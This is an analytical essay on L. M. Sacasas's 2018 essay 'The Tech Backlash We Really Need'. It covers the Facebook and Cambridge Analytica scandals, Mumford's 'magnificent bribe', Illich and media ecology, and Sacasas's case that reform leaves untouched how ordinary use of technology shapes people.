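# L. M. Sacasas's "The Tech Backlash We Really Need" and his critique of technology reform

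## The technology scandals of 2016 to 2018 and where Sacasas came from

In his 2018 *New Atlantis* essay "The Tech Backlash We Really Need," the American writer L. M. Sacasas argued that public anger at the big technology companies had focused on abuses and accidents, such as the theft of personal data, and overlooked how technology affects people when it works as its makers intend. He wrote that these ordinary effects matter most, and that a backlash that ignores them will probably leave the industry stronger than before.

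He was responding to a run of bad news, most of it about Facebook. During the 2016 US presidential election, false stories spread easily on the platform. People began to call them "fake news", a label they soon applied to almost anything. Then it came out that Russian agents had used Facebook advertisements to stir up racial and political tension among American voters. In May 2018, Democrats on the House intelligence committee released more than 3,500 advertisements linked to a Russian agency, as the Associated Press reported in *Facebook Shares Bounce Back To Pre-Scandal level* (2018).

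The worst scandal involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's campaign. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC 2019) later described the scheme. In the summer of 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, paid people a small fee to take a personality survey through a Facebook app. Almost half of them at first refused to share their profile data, so the app began falsely promising not to download their names or anything else that could identify them. Some 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, which also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, who had not taken the survey. Kogan and the firm turned the data into personality scores, matched the scores with US voter records and used the result to target political advertising.

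According to the FTC, Facebook announced in April 2014 that apps could no longer collect data on a user's friends, but it gave existing apps another year, and Kogan had repurposed an existing app. Lying to the survey-takers was plainly an abuse, but the app collected their friends' data through a feature that Facebook had built for developers and still allowed them to use. This difference bears on Sacasas's later critique.

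The New York Times and The Observer broke the story in March 2018 and reported a figure of 50 million users, according to DW's *Facebook says more users suffered data breaches* (2018). Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, raised the number to "up to 87 million" in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (2018). Sacasas wrote "more than 87 million", although Facebook had given 87 million as the maximum.

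It is doubtful that any of this moved voters much. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, reviewed about 700 terabytes of data and concluded that Cambridge Analytica had built its models mostly from off-the-shelf analytical tools. It also found evidence that the firm's own staff worried about the claims its leaders made about its influence. But the breach of privacy was real. The FTC found in a final opinion that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users. The firm, by then bankrupt, never answered the complaint. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

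Investors reacted faster than regulators. Facebook lost $75 billion in market value within a week, according to Sacasas, or roughly $74 billion, according to Wong in *Facebook's Stock Took A Massive Dive This Week*. Fortune (2018) reported that the loss passed $100 billion as the FTC confirmed it was investigating. Eight weeks after the story broke, the shares had returned to their earlier price, and the company had reported a 49 percent rise in first-quarter revenue. Sacasas took the recovery as a sign that the "magnificent bribe" still worked. The phrase is the historian Lewis Mumford's, for material plenty offered on condition that people accept the system that provides it. Over 2018 as a whole, however, the shares fell some 27 percent, according to Fortune (2021), before rising again in 2019.

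Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's co-founder and chief executive, had meanwhile apologised. In early April he told reporters, in remarks that KQED carried, that Facebook had not taken a broad enough view of its responsibility, and he listed fake news, foreign interference in elections, hate speech and data privacy among the harms. Later that month he testified before Congress. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how a company that gave its service away could make money, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." Sacasas thought the hearing chiefly showed that many members of Congress did not know the business well enough to question Zuckerberg about it. The few pointed questions concerned the protection of users' data. Sacasas wrote that no one seemed worried that election campaigns had come to depend on collecting voter data and using it to target messages.

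The attitude Sacasas describes certainly existed, though his description of two days of questioning is sweeping. Elizabeth Denham, who led the British investigation, told Parliament in the ICO letter that digital campaign techniques were a permanent part of elections and a positive development, as long as citizens could trust how parties used their data. Sacasas objects to that view more than to anything Cambridge Analytica did.

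### The word "techlash" and what the critics wanted

Other companies also faced criticism. Representatives of Google and Twitter appeared before Congress alongside Facebook's in October 2017 to answer questions about Russian interference. Two investor groups pressed Apple in January 2018 over the hold its iPhones had on children. In March, Uber and Tesla were criticized over fatal accidents involving their autonomous vehicles, and YouTube was criticized over disturbing videos on its children's channel. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, was among the former insiders who confessed to their part, saying the early aim had been to take up as much of people's time and attention as the company could.

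Journalists and politicians called all this the "techlash". The language columnist Ben Zimmer (2019), writing in the Wall Street Journal, followed Oxford Dictionaries in tracing the word to an article by Adrian Wooldridge in The Economist of November 2013. Tennant (2014) explained in *Expect a Public Backlash Against the Uber-Rich Tech Elite* that Wooldridge expected the public to turn on the excesses of the sector's newly rich, who would join bankers and oilmen as public villains. By 2018, when Oxford shortlisted "techlash" for its word of the year, the meaning had widened to a "strong and widespread negative reaction" to the growing power of large technology companies (Oxford's definition, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2020).

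The critics wanted different things. Some users urged one another to leave Facebook, under the hashtag #DeleteFacebook. Many commentators wanted regulation, above all of data collection and targeted political advertising. Some computer scientists hoped that the Cambridge Analytica scandal would do for their field what the atomic bomb had done for physics, and push it to adopt a professional code of ethics. Some designers wanted products that demanded less of people's attention. By the next presidential campaign, the demands had grown. The Columbia Journalism Review described Democratic candidates who wanted to break up the largest companies, Republicans who accused the platforms of partisan bias, and broad public support for tougher antitrust rules.

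### Sacasas's route into the subject

Sacasas, who also goes by Michael, earned a master's degree in theological studies from Reformed Theological Seminary in 2002 and worked for years as a teacher and school administrator, according to his biography at Cardus, a Christian think tank. He is not an engineer or a policy specialist. He later began a doctorate at the University of Central Florida on technology and society, focusing on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. He made his name with a blog, The Frailest Thing, which he started as a place to think aloud about his course reading. He has variously dated its launch to summer 2009, late 2009 and summer 2010. The title comes from Blaise Pascal, who called life "the frailest thing in the world".

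He never finished the dissertation, as he told readers in his farewell post when he closed the blog in 2019 to concentrate on a newsletter, The Convivial Society. When the 2018 essay came out, he was teaching in Winter Park, Florida, and directing a small center on ethics and technology at the Greystone Theological Institute. He has since become executive director of the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, which brings students, faculty and local people together to study the Christian intellectual tradition and welcomes non-Christians.

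The theology matters to Sacasas's argument, though he seldom emphasizes it. In an interview with the newsletter Connective Tissue, *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, he traced his interest to the question of why believers who sincerely profess certain values so often fail to live by them. One answer in his tradition was that they needed better instruction. The sociologist Craig Gay offered him another, that economic, political and technological structures train people in habits below the level of conscious belief, and that these habits override the values they profess. Since then his subject has been formation, the shaping of a person's habits, perception and character by repeated use of a technology.

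It also gives him a standard from outside technology by which to judge it. In an early post on what drives critics like himself, which he reposted on The Frailest Thing, Sacasas observed that music critics love music, but critics of technology usually love something else, such as friendship or a healthy community, and judge technology by how it affects what they love. He thought they should say openly what that is. A reader who does not share his picture of a good life can therefore accept many of his observations and still reject his judgments.

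### Ellul, Illich and the media ecologists

In naming the newsletter, Sacasas took "convivial" from Ivan Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* as a contrast to *The Technological Society* by Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian who died in 1994.

Ellul used the word technique for the drive to find the most efficient method in every area of life. Machines are only one part of it. An advertising campaign that tests every message on a sample of voters is technique, and so is a school that organises its teaching around measurable results. Ellul thought technique had escaped serious criticism because people judged it by its own standard, efficiency, by which it nearly always succeeds. He also argued, in a passage Sacasas quotes at length in his newsletter essay *The Human-Built World Is Not Built For Humans*, that the people who are supposed to bring technique under control cannot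 judge it independently, because they have already adapted to it through their schooling, their work and even the habit of crossing the street at traffic lights. Taken strictly, this argument would rule out Ellul's own books, so it works better as a warning that technique is hard to judge independently.

Illich, a Catholic priest and social critic, wrote from a research center he had founded in Cuernavaca, Mexico, and counted schools and hospitals as tools along with machines. *Tools for Conviviality* (Illich, 1973) defined conviviality as "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence". A convivial tool serves its user's purposes and leaves the user more capable. Sacasas's example in the Connective Tissue interview is the map, because people learn to find their way by using one. A satellite navigation device gets them to their destination faster, but after enough trips many of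 them can't cross their own town without it.

Illich's other lasting idea is that a tool can grow past the point where it does any good. His main example was medicine. He reckoned that around 1913 a patient first had a better than even chance of getting an effective treatment from a medical graduate, and for some decades the gains were easy to measure. By the mid-1950s medicine had crossed what he called a second watershed. Further expansion brought drug-resistant microbes, expensive treatment that extended the lives of the sick, and families who had lost the ability to care for their own dying. Illich argued that an institution past such a threshold first frustrates its own purpose and then becomes a danger to society. He wrote that a change of owners or managers would not help, in a passage that Sacasas (2026) was still posting for his readers in September 2026.

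The threshold is hard to identify. Illich conceded that no quantitative standard could add up the harms he had in mind, which included loneliness and illusion, and people in rich countries have continued to live longer since the 1950s. A critic can use his scheme to decide what to look for, but not to settle whether hospitals or social media have reached the point he describes.

Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian professor of literature, and Neil Postman, an American critic of education and television, founded the approach called media ecology. They treated a medium as an environment people live in, whatever its content. McLuhan's slogan "the medium is the message" means, roughly, that television changed households more than any one programme did. Postman argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that television led viewers to expect entertainment from politics, whether or not the broadcasts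 were accurate. Sacasas took from this school the idea that tools affect how people perceive the world as well as how they act on it. He also uses its comparison of a new technology to a new species, which changes a whole ecosystem because everything else in it has to adjust. This did not commit him to technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change in a fixed direction whatever people choose. The front page of his blog quoted McLuhan to the effect that nothing is inevitable while people are willing to think about what is happening.

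Cars illustrate the difference this makes. Most public argument about them concerns their use, such as whether the driver is sober, how fast the traffic should go and whether the brakes work. Licences, speed limits and seat belts are sensible answers that save lives, but they don't address what cars do to drivers and everyone else even when each journey goes well. Illich claimed that once motor transport had grown large enough, it put more distance between places than it helped people cover, and took up more of society's time than it saved.

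Illich also told a story, which The Convivial Society repeats, about a Mexican village that saw no more than a dozen cars a day. A man was playing dominoes on the new hard-surfaced road in front of his house, where he had probably sat since his youth, when a speeding car killed him. The tourist who reported this to Illich was deeply upset but still said that the man "had it coming to him". Sacasas had returned to Illich after news of an American infrastructure bill that included money for research on beacons to make cyclists and pedestrians visible to self-driving vehicles. As he thought about the domino player, the anxious way he drilled his own children to watch for cars began to seem absurd to him. A beacon might well save a cyclist's life, but it would also be one more thing a person had to wear before going out on the road.

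## The 2018 essay and its case against reform

In "The Tech Backlash We Really Need", Sacasas argues that most of the remedies proposed in 2018 were like a beacon that makes a cyclist safer but doesn't change the traffic. He begins by asking what the backlash was against, and finds only "a limited series of reactions" to particular cases of carelessness or bad conduct, not a revolt against technology's place in modern life.

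Some critics treated these cases as accidents. Sacasas draws here on the French theorist Paul Virilio, who wrote that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. The computer scientists who wanted a code of ethics after Cambridge Analytica saw the scandal as this kind of accident. Other critics blamed malicious users or companies that put profit first. Sacasas thinks the two explanations are linked, because a company that has behaved badly can call the result an unintended consequence.

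Sacasas accepts that both are partly true, but they keep attention on failure and misuse. He is more concerned with technology that works so well that people have stopped noticing it. Nobody holds an inquiry into a ferry that has run on time for thirty years, as they would into a shipwreck, though half the island may by then work and shop on the mainland because of it. When such a system breaks down, people notice it again, but Sacasas observes that they then worry about its fragility and rarely reconsider how much they depend on it.

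Sacasas asserts that ordinary use matters most without really arguing for it. This can't be true of every technology, since one explosion at a chemical plant may matter more to the neighbours than decades of normal running. It is more plausible of social media, which billions of people use daily and which seldom fails dramatically.

### Mumford's bribe

Sacasas draws on Mumford's *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) to explain why public anger so seldom reaches the ordinary use of technology, even though that use matters so much. Mumford held that two kinds of technology had coexisted since the late Stone Age. Democratic technics is small in scale, weak but durable, and the craftsman or farmer who uses it stays in charge. Authoritarian technics organises great numbers of people from the centre, which makes it powerful, but it is unstable. Its earliest form, under the first kings,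 depended on slavery and forced labour, and collapsed whenever the chain of command broke.

Mumford thought modern industry had overcome these weaknesses. Machines replaced labourers who might disobey, and the system distributed its goods so widely that it needed little force. The magnificent bribe covers food, housing, transport, medical care and entertainment, in quantities that even a privileged few could hardly have had before. In return, people must ask for nothing else and take what the system offers in the amounts it requires.

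Mumford meant the word "magnificent" seriously. Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology, points out in Real Life's *The Magnificent Bribe* that Mumford rode in cars, flew on planes and phoned friends, and that he warned against rejecting such products out of hand. He worried about the larger system that people joined by using them. Sacasas's blog post of the passage, The Frailest Thing's *The Magnificent Bribe* (2018), includes a sentence that he left out of the essay: "Once one opts for the system no further choice remains." In the essay he says only that it may be too late to refuse the bribe altogether, and that people should at least understand its terms.

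The idea explains how someone could be furious with Facebook in March and still post photographs there in May. But it may explain this too easily, since a user who stays because the bribe has worked looks the same as one who has weighed the risk to her data against keeping up with relatives and sensibly decided to stay. An article in The Daily Economy complains that critics of technology overlook the needs and wants that new tools satisfy, and Sacasas needs an answer to this. He recognized the difficulty in *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, published on The Frailest Thing, where he asked other critics what they would do if most people were "perfectly content trading their data for convenience".

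A defender of Mumford could reply that a bargain is fair only if it leaves the alternatives available, however content the user is, and that the kind Mumford describes removes them. Loeb remarks that going without a smartphone is now perhaps more a sign of privilege than having one. A critic could check whether refusing becomes harder as more people accept, but Sacasas doesn't do so in the essay. He writes that tech backlashes "never amount to much", but the only earlier one he mentions is the 2014 outrage over Facebook's experiments on its users' moods.

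### A Facebook without abuses

Sacasas imagines lawmakers and companies settling every complaint about data collection, privacy and targeted political advertising, justly enough to satisfy most critics. He thinks the important questions would still be open: what kinds of speech social media would encourage or discourage if it became the default public square, what sort of political person someone becomes by using it every day, and what that person would come to understand "community" or "political action" to mean.

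This resembles a controlled comparison, because any effects that remain once the abuses are removed must come from use itself. A woman on this reformed Facebook could still post her opinions to several hundred acquaintances and see within minutes how many approved. After ten years, that might have changed how she argues, however carefully the company had handled her data. Sacasas doesn't work through a case like this, and he cites no research on such effects. The thought experiment shows that reform would leave open the question of how use affects people, but those effects could be small, or even good.

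These questions rest on a more general one about limits. Sacasas asks whether there is "a scale conducive to our flourishing as the sorts of creatures we are". He thinks people find it hard to accept limits on what they can or ought to know, on the size of a community that can sustain lasting relationships, and on their power over nature. He quotes the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry, who argued in Harper's in 2008 that limits, properly understood, encourage people to make more of what they have. Berry's examples, in an extract in Gathering in Light's *Faustian economics*, include the five acts of a play and the fourteen lines of a sonnet. A sonnet can keep yielding new meaning for years, and by the same reasoning a small town might be enough for a lifetime.

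Early readers picked out this passage. Loftus (2018), a physician writing for the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, used it against the common view that technology's problems come from user error. He thought people misuse many technologies because these make a mockery of human limits, and that it is harder to keep a sense of proportion in justice when one can destroy a distant village by pressing a button. A columnist at Patheos agreed that people should respect some limits, but answered that the ambition to overcome limits is also part of being human, and that technology has helped people overcome them from the beginning. The objection is fair, since short sight is also a limit and nobody objects to correcting it with glasses. Sacasas needs a way to distinguish limits like the sonnet's from limits like short sight, and the essay doesn't give one.

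Sacasas then turns to what he calls the project of managing human life through big data and artificial intelligence. He writes that people once handed physical labour to machines and can now hand over cognitive, emotional and ethical labour as well. Apps offer to monitor and manage their relationships, health, moods and money. When we accept this management, he says, we "outsource our volition and our judgment", while public debate is limited to whether the terms of service are readable and the data secure.

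Sacasas moves quickly here from handing over labour to handing over the will. Someone who sets her phone to remind her to ring her mother has made a decision, and the phone helps her keep to it. If an app worked out which friends she was neglecting and told her whom to ring, and she got used to obeying it, she would have handed over the decision as well. Sacasas's charge fits the second case much better, but many apps in 2018 were closer to the first.

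### Quitting, regulating, redesigning

Sacasas next considers the proposed responses. Siva Vaidhyanathan, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, opposed the #DeleteFacebook campaign in the New York Times. Hot Air's *Don’t delete Facebook. Do something about it* (2018) quotes his argument that Facebook, with more than 2.1 billion users, would barely be affected if tens of thousands of Americans left. Quitting was also a privilege, he wrote, because Facebook was the only news source that mattered in much of the developing world. He argued that if the people who cared most about privacy and civil discourse left, the platform would be worse for everyone else.

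The literary scholar Alan Jacobs disagreed, replying on the website of The New Atlantis that a person can close a Facebook account and still press for antitrust action. He also doubted that reasonable people did much good by staying, since Facebook's algorithms made it unlikely that their friends would regularly see what they wrote. In *Delete Facebook*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff more bluntly compares staying for the sake of poorer users to staying in a crack house for the sake of the other addicts. Jacobs seems right about activism, but his answer doesn't help people who can get online only through Facebook.

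The campaign faltered anyway, and Sacasas thought this proved its critics partly right. One widely reported survey seemed to show that the campaign had succeeded. Of 1,000 Americans questioned by the research firm Tech.pinions, 9 percent said they had deleted their Facebook accounts. TechRadar's *Nearly one in 10 Americans have deleted their Facebook accounts, survey says* applied the survey's percentages to Facebook's roughly 214 million American users and estimated that about 19 million accounts had been deleted.

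Sacasas didn't believe it. Some people in the survey had never had a Facebook account, so the percentage of respondents who had quit was not the percentage of Facebook users who had quit. The survey also did not specify when people had quit, or include a question about whether Cambridge Analytica was the reason. Other figures suggested that Facebook had more American users in April than a year earlier, and that daily use had risen since March. Fortune (2018), however, described all 1,000 respondents as Facebook users and said the 9 percent had left over privacy. Tiso (2018), writing in New Humanist, noted that Google searches for the hashtag peaked on 18 March and had almost disappeared by the end of April, and that only Facebook knew how many people had left.

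Many who thought quitting Facebook was futile wanted regulation instead. The Nation's *Don't Delete Facebook, Regulate It* proposed treating the company like any other vital utility. Sacasas writes that governments should intervene wherever they can secure more just and equitable outcomes, and he thinks companies are unlikely to regulate themselves in their users' interest. But he doubts that politicians have the will or the competence to regulate them. His larger reservation is that law will not address the deeper consequences of digital technology, particularly when that technology has already shaped the political debate over the law.

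The utility proposal illustrates his worry. A government that regulates the water company assumes everyone will keep needing water, and one that treated Facebook the same way would be accepting it as permanent. But Sacasas underrates the law. A ban on smoking in restaurants changes ordinary habits, and it deals with a product that does its harm when people use it exactly as intended. A law that kept phones out of classrooms would be similar.

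Sacasas is most interested in the Center for Humane Technology, which he calls in many respects the best the backlash can offer. Its leading figure, Tristan Harris, had been a design ethicist at Google, where he worked on how products steer people's attention. Nusca (2018), in *It's Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products*, reported a talk in which Harris said that behind every app were 1,000 engineers trying to keep people using it. He asked how designers could make default settings work for everybody, with fewer interruptions from the phone. The Center set out to inspire humane design, apply political pressure, bring about a cultural awakening and engage employees of technology companies.

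On its website the Center promised technology in line with "our humanity and how we want to live". Sacasas asks who this "we" is. The promise depends on broad public agreement about what a good human life is, and he doubts that this agreement exists. He traces the problem to liberal democracy, which is supposed to be neutral between competing ideas of the good life, protecting people's rights and leaving them free to pursue their own. Sacasas argues that technology has thrived under this neutrality because no strong shared idea of human flourishing restrained it, and that it may now be undermining the institutions liberal democracy needs. In *Why We Can’t Have Humane Technology*, published on The Frailest Thing, he had called this a vicious cycle, in which technology advances because there is no consensus and makes a consensus harder to imagine.

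By 2019 Harris also wanted the law to make Google and Facebook pay for harms their products caused, according to Axios's *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019). In 2020 he appeared in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. The Center has since turned to AI. Futures Garden's *Center for Humane Technology*, a hostile profile, calls the Center the most influential popularizer of AI doom and says it argues in Washington that open-source AI models pose an existential risk.

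### How much of this follows

The thought experiment does show that privacy law and limits on targeted advertising are incomplete, as long as years of using a platform have some effect on the user. Few reformers would deny this premise, and Harris started from it. He complained about apps that held people's attention just as their designers had planned, so his complaint would still apply in the thought experiment, as would Sacasas's own questions. If Apple redesigned the phone to interrupt people less, its owners might well form different habits. To criticize the Center, Sacasas therefore has to rely on his other argument, about the lack of agreement on how to live.

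His claim that the backlash will probably strengthen the industry is different because it is about cause and effect. He argues that critics who accept the system help it by "working out its bugs". His evidence is that Facebook's share price and user numbers held up, which shows that the company survived the criticism but not that it gained from it. Showing a gain would require an estimate of how the company would have done without the backlash. He also forecasts that the companies will come through unscathed "so long as the bribe remains sufficiently enticing". That condition makes the forecast hard to refute, since if a company did suffer, one could say that the bribe had lost its appeal.

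Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel came closer to supplying a mechanism in *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*, an essay published the same spring. In January 2018 Zuckerberg had announced that Facebook would prioritise "time well spent", the name of Harris's earlier advocacy group. Time on the platform fell by around 5 percent, or some 50 million hours a day. Tarnoff and Weigel argued that Facebook could afford this. The company used a measure of how close any two users were, called "coefficient", to choose what people saw and to target advertisements. A message raised the measure more than a like did, so an hour of conversation between friends gave Facebook better data than an hour of viral videos. Sheryl Sandberg, a Facebook executive, said the shift would create "more monetisation opportunities".

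This shows how a company could adopt a reformer's language and expect to profit from it, but not that it did profit. Sacasas, answering the two writers in The Frailest Thing, called it "obvious enough" that the industry would absorb this kind of criticism and grow stronger. That isn't obvious, because a company can profit from one reform and lose from another. Sandberg, for example, would presumably have disliked a tax on targeted advertising.

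Sacasas disagreed with Tarnoff and Weigel about what to do. They wanted democratic control, with ventures such as a user-owned Facebook. He replied that a publicly owned Facebook might be just as bad for social and political life, and that "society as a whole" is too divided to take the collective action they had in mind. He added that every critic of technology relies on some idea of what people are for.

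He faults the Center for lacking an agreed idea but doesn't set out his own in the 2018 essay. In his defence, he wasn't offering to redesign products for hundreds of millions of strangers, and anyone who does offer this in the name of "our humanity" owes more of an explanation. He had also suggested, in his earlier post on the Center, that people may be able to talk meaningfully about flourishing only within communities that share and practise a vision of the good life. If so, he could hardly have supplied a definition for everyone, but he then faces the same difficulty as the Center. He called his essay "The Tech Backlash We Really Need", and a reader can ask the same question about his "we" that he asked about the Center's.

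Reformers may not need so much agreement. People who disagree about the good life can still agree that a child should sleep. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Reengineered*, Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger go further and argue that respect for disagreement is itself a reason to restrain technology. They argue that a society committed to many ways of living has to build a world in which people can pursue them, and that this requires freedom to be off, meaning not always connected, and freedom from "engineered determinism". If they are right, Sacasas's argument about neutrality is weaker, because a liberal state could limit technology without first deciding how everyone should live.

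The essay closes with a call for "alternative configurations of the technological order" but doesn't name one. Mumford had been more specific. He wanted cities redesigned for walkers, childbirth with less hospital routine and more initiative for the mother, and kinds of skilled work that mass production makes unprofitable. Sacasas could fairly answer that an eight-page essay can diagnose a problem without solving it. He writes that his argument is no case for "either inaction or despair", and in the earlier post he had refused to call a reform useless just because it left the larger problem alone. Early in 2018 he had also made a small change of his own, giving up his blog's Facebook page, cutting back on Twitter and starting a newsletter, The Convivial Society. He announced this in a post archived with The Frailest Thing's *DNA Kits, Alchemy, and the Essence of Technology*. He liked newsletters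 as a "non-coercive tool" because they arrive only as long as the reader wants them.

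## From 2018 to 2023, how use shapes the user and what reform changed

In the spring essay, Sacasas asked what sort of person someone becomes by using Facebook every day, but left the question open. He returned to it a few months later in *How Facebook Deforms Us* (2018), a review of *Antisocial Media* by Siva Vaidhyanathan, the media scholar who had urged people not to delete their accounts.

Vaidhyanathan's diagnosis is more severe than his remedies. "The problem with Facebook is Facebook," he writes, meaning both how it works and how people use it. He thinks it feeds people's worst appetites and weakens their ability to think together about common problems. He wants comprehensive privacy law and antitrust action to separate Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp, though he expects neither soon in the United States. He also hopes for a long effort to strengthen libraries, schools, universities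 and the norms that keep a democracy working.

Sacasas accepted Vaidhyanathan's view that Facebook damages people's capacity to deliberate, but concluded that, to the extent this was true, Vaidhyanathan's proposed remedy would probably fail. Facebook would also be damaging the schools, civic groups and voters he was counting on to restrain it, which Sacasas called a vicious cycle. Sacasas also disputed Vaidhyanathan's claim that Facebook had probably been good for individuals on balance because they would otherwise have quit. Vaidhyanathan himself had compared Facebook's design to that of casinos, and few people would conclude that slot machines are good for gamblers because gamblers keep using them.

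The argument depends on Vaidhyanathan's diagnosis, which Robert Gorwa, who studies platform policy, thought was overstated. In *The Last of the Unicorns*, Gorwa (2019) complained that Vaidhyanathan's book treated as settled several matters that scholars still dispute, including social media addiction and the "filter bubbles" that supposedly shut people off from opposing views. If the harm is smaller than Vaidhyanathan believes, the institutions are better able to respond. Gorwa also thought that campaigners and governments could hold Facebook accountable, as they had other global corporations. Nestlé, for example, changed how it marketed infant formula in poor countries after more than a decade of research and a seven-year boycott. But Gorwa conceded that this marketing was never central to Nestlé's business, whereas Facebook's business depends on holding people's attention.

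### From habit to character

Sacasas took his account of how use shapes the user from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Repeated actions become habits, habits become inclinations, and inclinations become virtues or vices, which make up a person's character. On this view, Facebook is a "moral formation machine", regardless of what its founder intended.

A hypothetical user, who is not in Sacasas's essay, can illustrate these steps. A father photographs his daughter's birthday and posts the picture, and his friends like it. After a few years of posting, he looks for a good shot before he looks at the cake. Later, an outing that nobody saw feels slightly wasted to him. By then he is used to being watched and likes it, and he brings that attitude to his friendships and his politics. He never decided to change in this way, and the change didn't require Facebook to lie to him or leak his data.

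The first essay lacked this account of how ordinary use could change someone. But plenty of people post birthday photographs for years and care no more about an audience than they did before, and Sacasas cites no study of how many. He also departs somewhat from Aristotle, who thought virtue required a person to act knowingly and by choice, and who held people partly responsible for their characters because the actions that formed those characters had been up to them. Sacasas emphasizes formation that people don't notice, and writes that there is "no opting out of this dynamic". Someone who closes her account has presumably opted out, though, and he ends the review by suggesting that more people should.

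Sacasas's main example is privacy. Vaidhyanathan wanted new norms for how people guard their own privacy and treat other people's, now that anyone with a phone can expose a neighbour. Sacasas replied that few people had ever been able to explain what privacy was, and they hadn't needed to, because it was a tacit moral sense, like knowing not to read a letter left open on someone's desk. Social media accustomed people to publicity until they expected and even craved it. The people who would have to revive the norms of privacy have therefore lost the habit of observing them.

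In the father's case, a law could stop Facebook from using the birthday photograph to target advertising, but it couldn't easily make him wonder whether his daughter wants four hundred people to see it. I think this part of the argument holds up well.

Sacasas's further claim, that people shaped by social media are unlikely to renew privacy at all, looks weaker. Facebook had been open to the public for more than a decade when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018 and California passed a privacy law the next month. Sacasas also grants that Americans' sense of privacy was weakening long before Facebook, so it is hard to say how much of the loss to blame on Facebook.

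### The Amish man on the bus

The review closes with a story from a book by Arthur Boers, who heard it from the Amish farmer and writer David Kline. An Amish man is on a bus with Protestant tourists, who ask how his people differ from other Christians. He asks how many of them own a television, and every hand goes up. He asks how many believe their children would be better off without it, and most of the hands, perhaps all, go up again. Then he asks who will get rid of the television when they get home. Nobody raises a hand, and he tells them that this is the difference.

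Sacasas uses the story to argue that recognizing a harm isn't enough. In his view, the Amish still have the kind of strong institutions and norms Vaidhyanathan hopes to revive because they have been willing to give things up for the health of their community. Vaidhyanathan, who wrote that he had no plans to leave Facebook, is in this sense one of the tourists, and Sacasas is too, up to a point. He admits that he has kept his account, mainly for self-promotion, because he finds it hard to cut his last tie to childhood friends and distant relatives. He says even that has come to feel like a moral compromise.

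A third-hand anecdote is poor evidence, and the tourists may not have been as weak as they look. They may have lacked a way of acting together. A family that gives up television on its own bears all the drawbacks, and its children still go to a school where everyone is talking about last night's programme, whereas an Amish family has neighbours who live by the same rule.

### Why fact-checking disappoints

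*The Analog City and the Digital City* (Sacasas, 2020) extended the argument from users' character to politics. Sacasas borrowed the image of two cities from Saint Augustine, who described believers and unbelievers as two communities sharing the same streets and markets. For Sacasas, people whose habits come from print and broadcasting share a public life with people whose habits come from the internet. Remedies that make sense to the first group may mean little to the second.

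Fact-checking is one of these remedies, and many observers called for more of it after the 2016 election. Sacasas describes his own reaction as divided. The part of him that print had formed approved, another part couldn't believe that anyone thought fact-checking was adequate, and a third, which the internet was already reshaping, shrugged.

Sacasas argues that when facts are scarce, people tend to believe what they hear. As facts multiply, they become more sceptical, because the truth seems harder to find. When the supply is practically unlimited, they can find facts to support any view, and they begin to doubt that there is a truth to find. Suppose a woman reads that her town is hiding a problem with its water, and then reads a fact-check that denies it. Within minutes she can learn who funds the fact-checkers, and find a chemist who disagrees with them and another town that did lie about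 its water. All of this may be accurate. More fact-checking would only give her more to choose from, and Sacasas thinks it may sometimes make matters worse.

This helps explain why a fact-check rarely ends an argument. A fact-check can still help another resident who has no suspicions about the town and only wants to know whether to boil the water. Sacasas gives no evidence about how many readers are like her.

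### Is this determinism?

Vaidhyanathan had been a close colleague of Neil Postman's and admired him, but he wouldn't adopt Postman's media ecology approach because he thought it was technologically determinist, drawing "a strong, simple line of causation".

In *The postman always rings twice*, Rob Horning explains why this matters in politics. Postman said he rejected determinism, but Horning argues that he treated television's triumph as assured because he thought people would always choose amusement over effort. If a medium gets its power from human weakness, regulation seems irrelevant and critics can only tell people to examine their souls. Horning would rather they asked what economic interests drive a technology and how to distribute its power better. Horning is writing about Postman, but Sacasas is open to the same criticism.

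In the review, Sacasas says the charge needs a much longer discussion and quotes the McLuhan line about inevitability that he also used as his blog's motto. He agrees that Facebook's rise could have gone otherwise, but calls this irrelevant because, however Facebook reached its position, it will shape the people who live their lives through it. By 2020 he was more careful, warning against "crassly deterministic just-so stories" and writing that ideology, economics and existing politics would all affect what digital media did to America.

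That is enough to answer Vaidhyanathan. A man can choose whether to smoke but not what smoke does to his lungs, and Sacasas sees Facebook in much the same way. But this argument isn't enough to support his case against reform. He also writes that the norms and institutions needed to put Facebook in its place "will never materialize", a prediction about what people will fail to do that is hard to reconcile with McLuhan's motto.

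His other borrowing from Aristotle does not help either. Aristotle explained a growing thing partly by its end, as an acorn tends towards the oak, and Sacasas suggests that Facebook too is growing along a path from which it "cannot altogether deviate". Unlike an acorn, however, Facebook can change course, because its engineers can rewrite its feed and a court or a legislature can sometimes make them do it.

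### Jacobs's complaint

In 2021, Alan Jacobs, who had argued for quitting Facebook, wrote in The New Atlantis' *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living* that what he called the "Standard Critique of Technology" is right but has made no difference. He found this critique in Illich, Postman, Ursula Franklin, Albert Borgmann and a few others. They hold that powerful technologies come to dominate the people they are supposed to serve, and that people should choose tools that serve human ends instead. The critique appears mostly in books, which few people read. Most people also prefer whatever saves mental effort and keeps them in step with their peers, and its proponents have no answer to that.

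Sacasas works in the same tradition, though Jacobs doesn't mention him. Jacobs takes his own suggestion from Daoism, by way of the philosopher Yuk Hui. The *Tao Te Ching* describes a village that has boats and carriages nobody rides, because the villagers are content without them. The picture is attractive, but it doesn't explain how the villagers became content.

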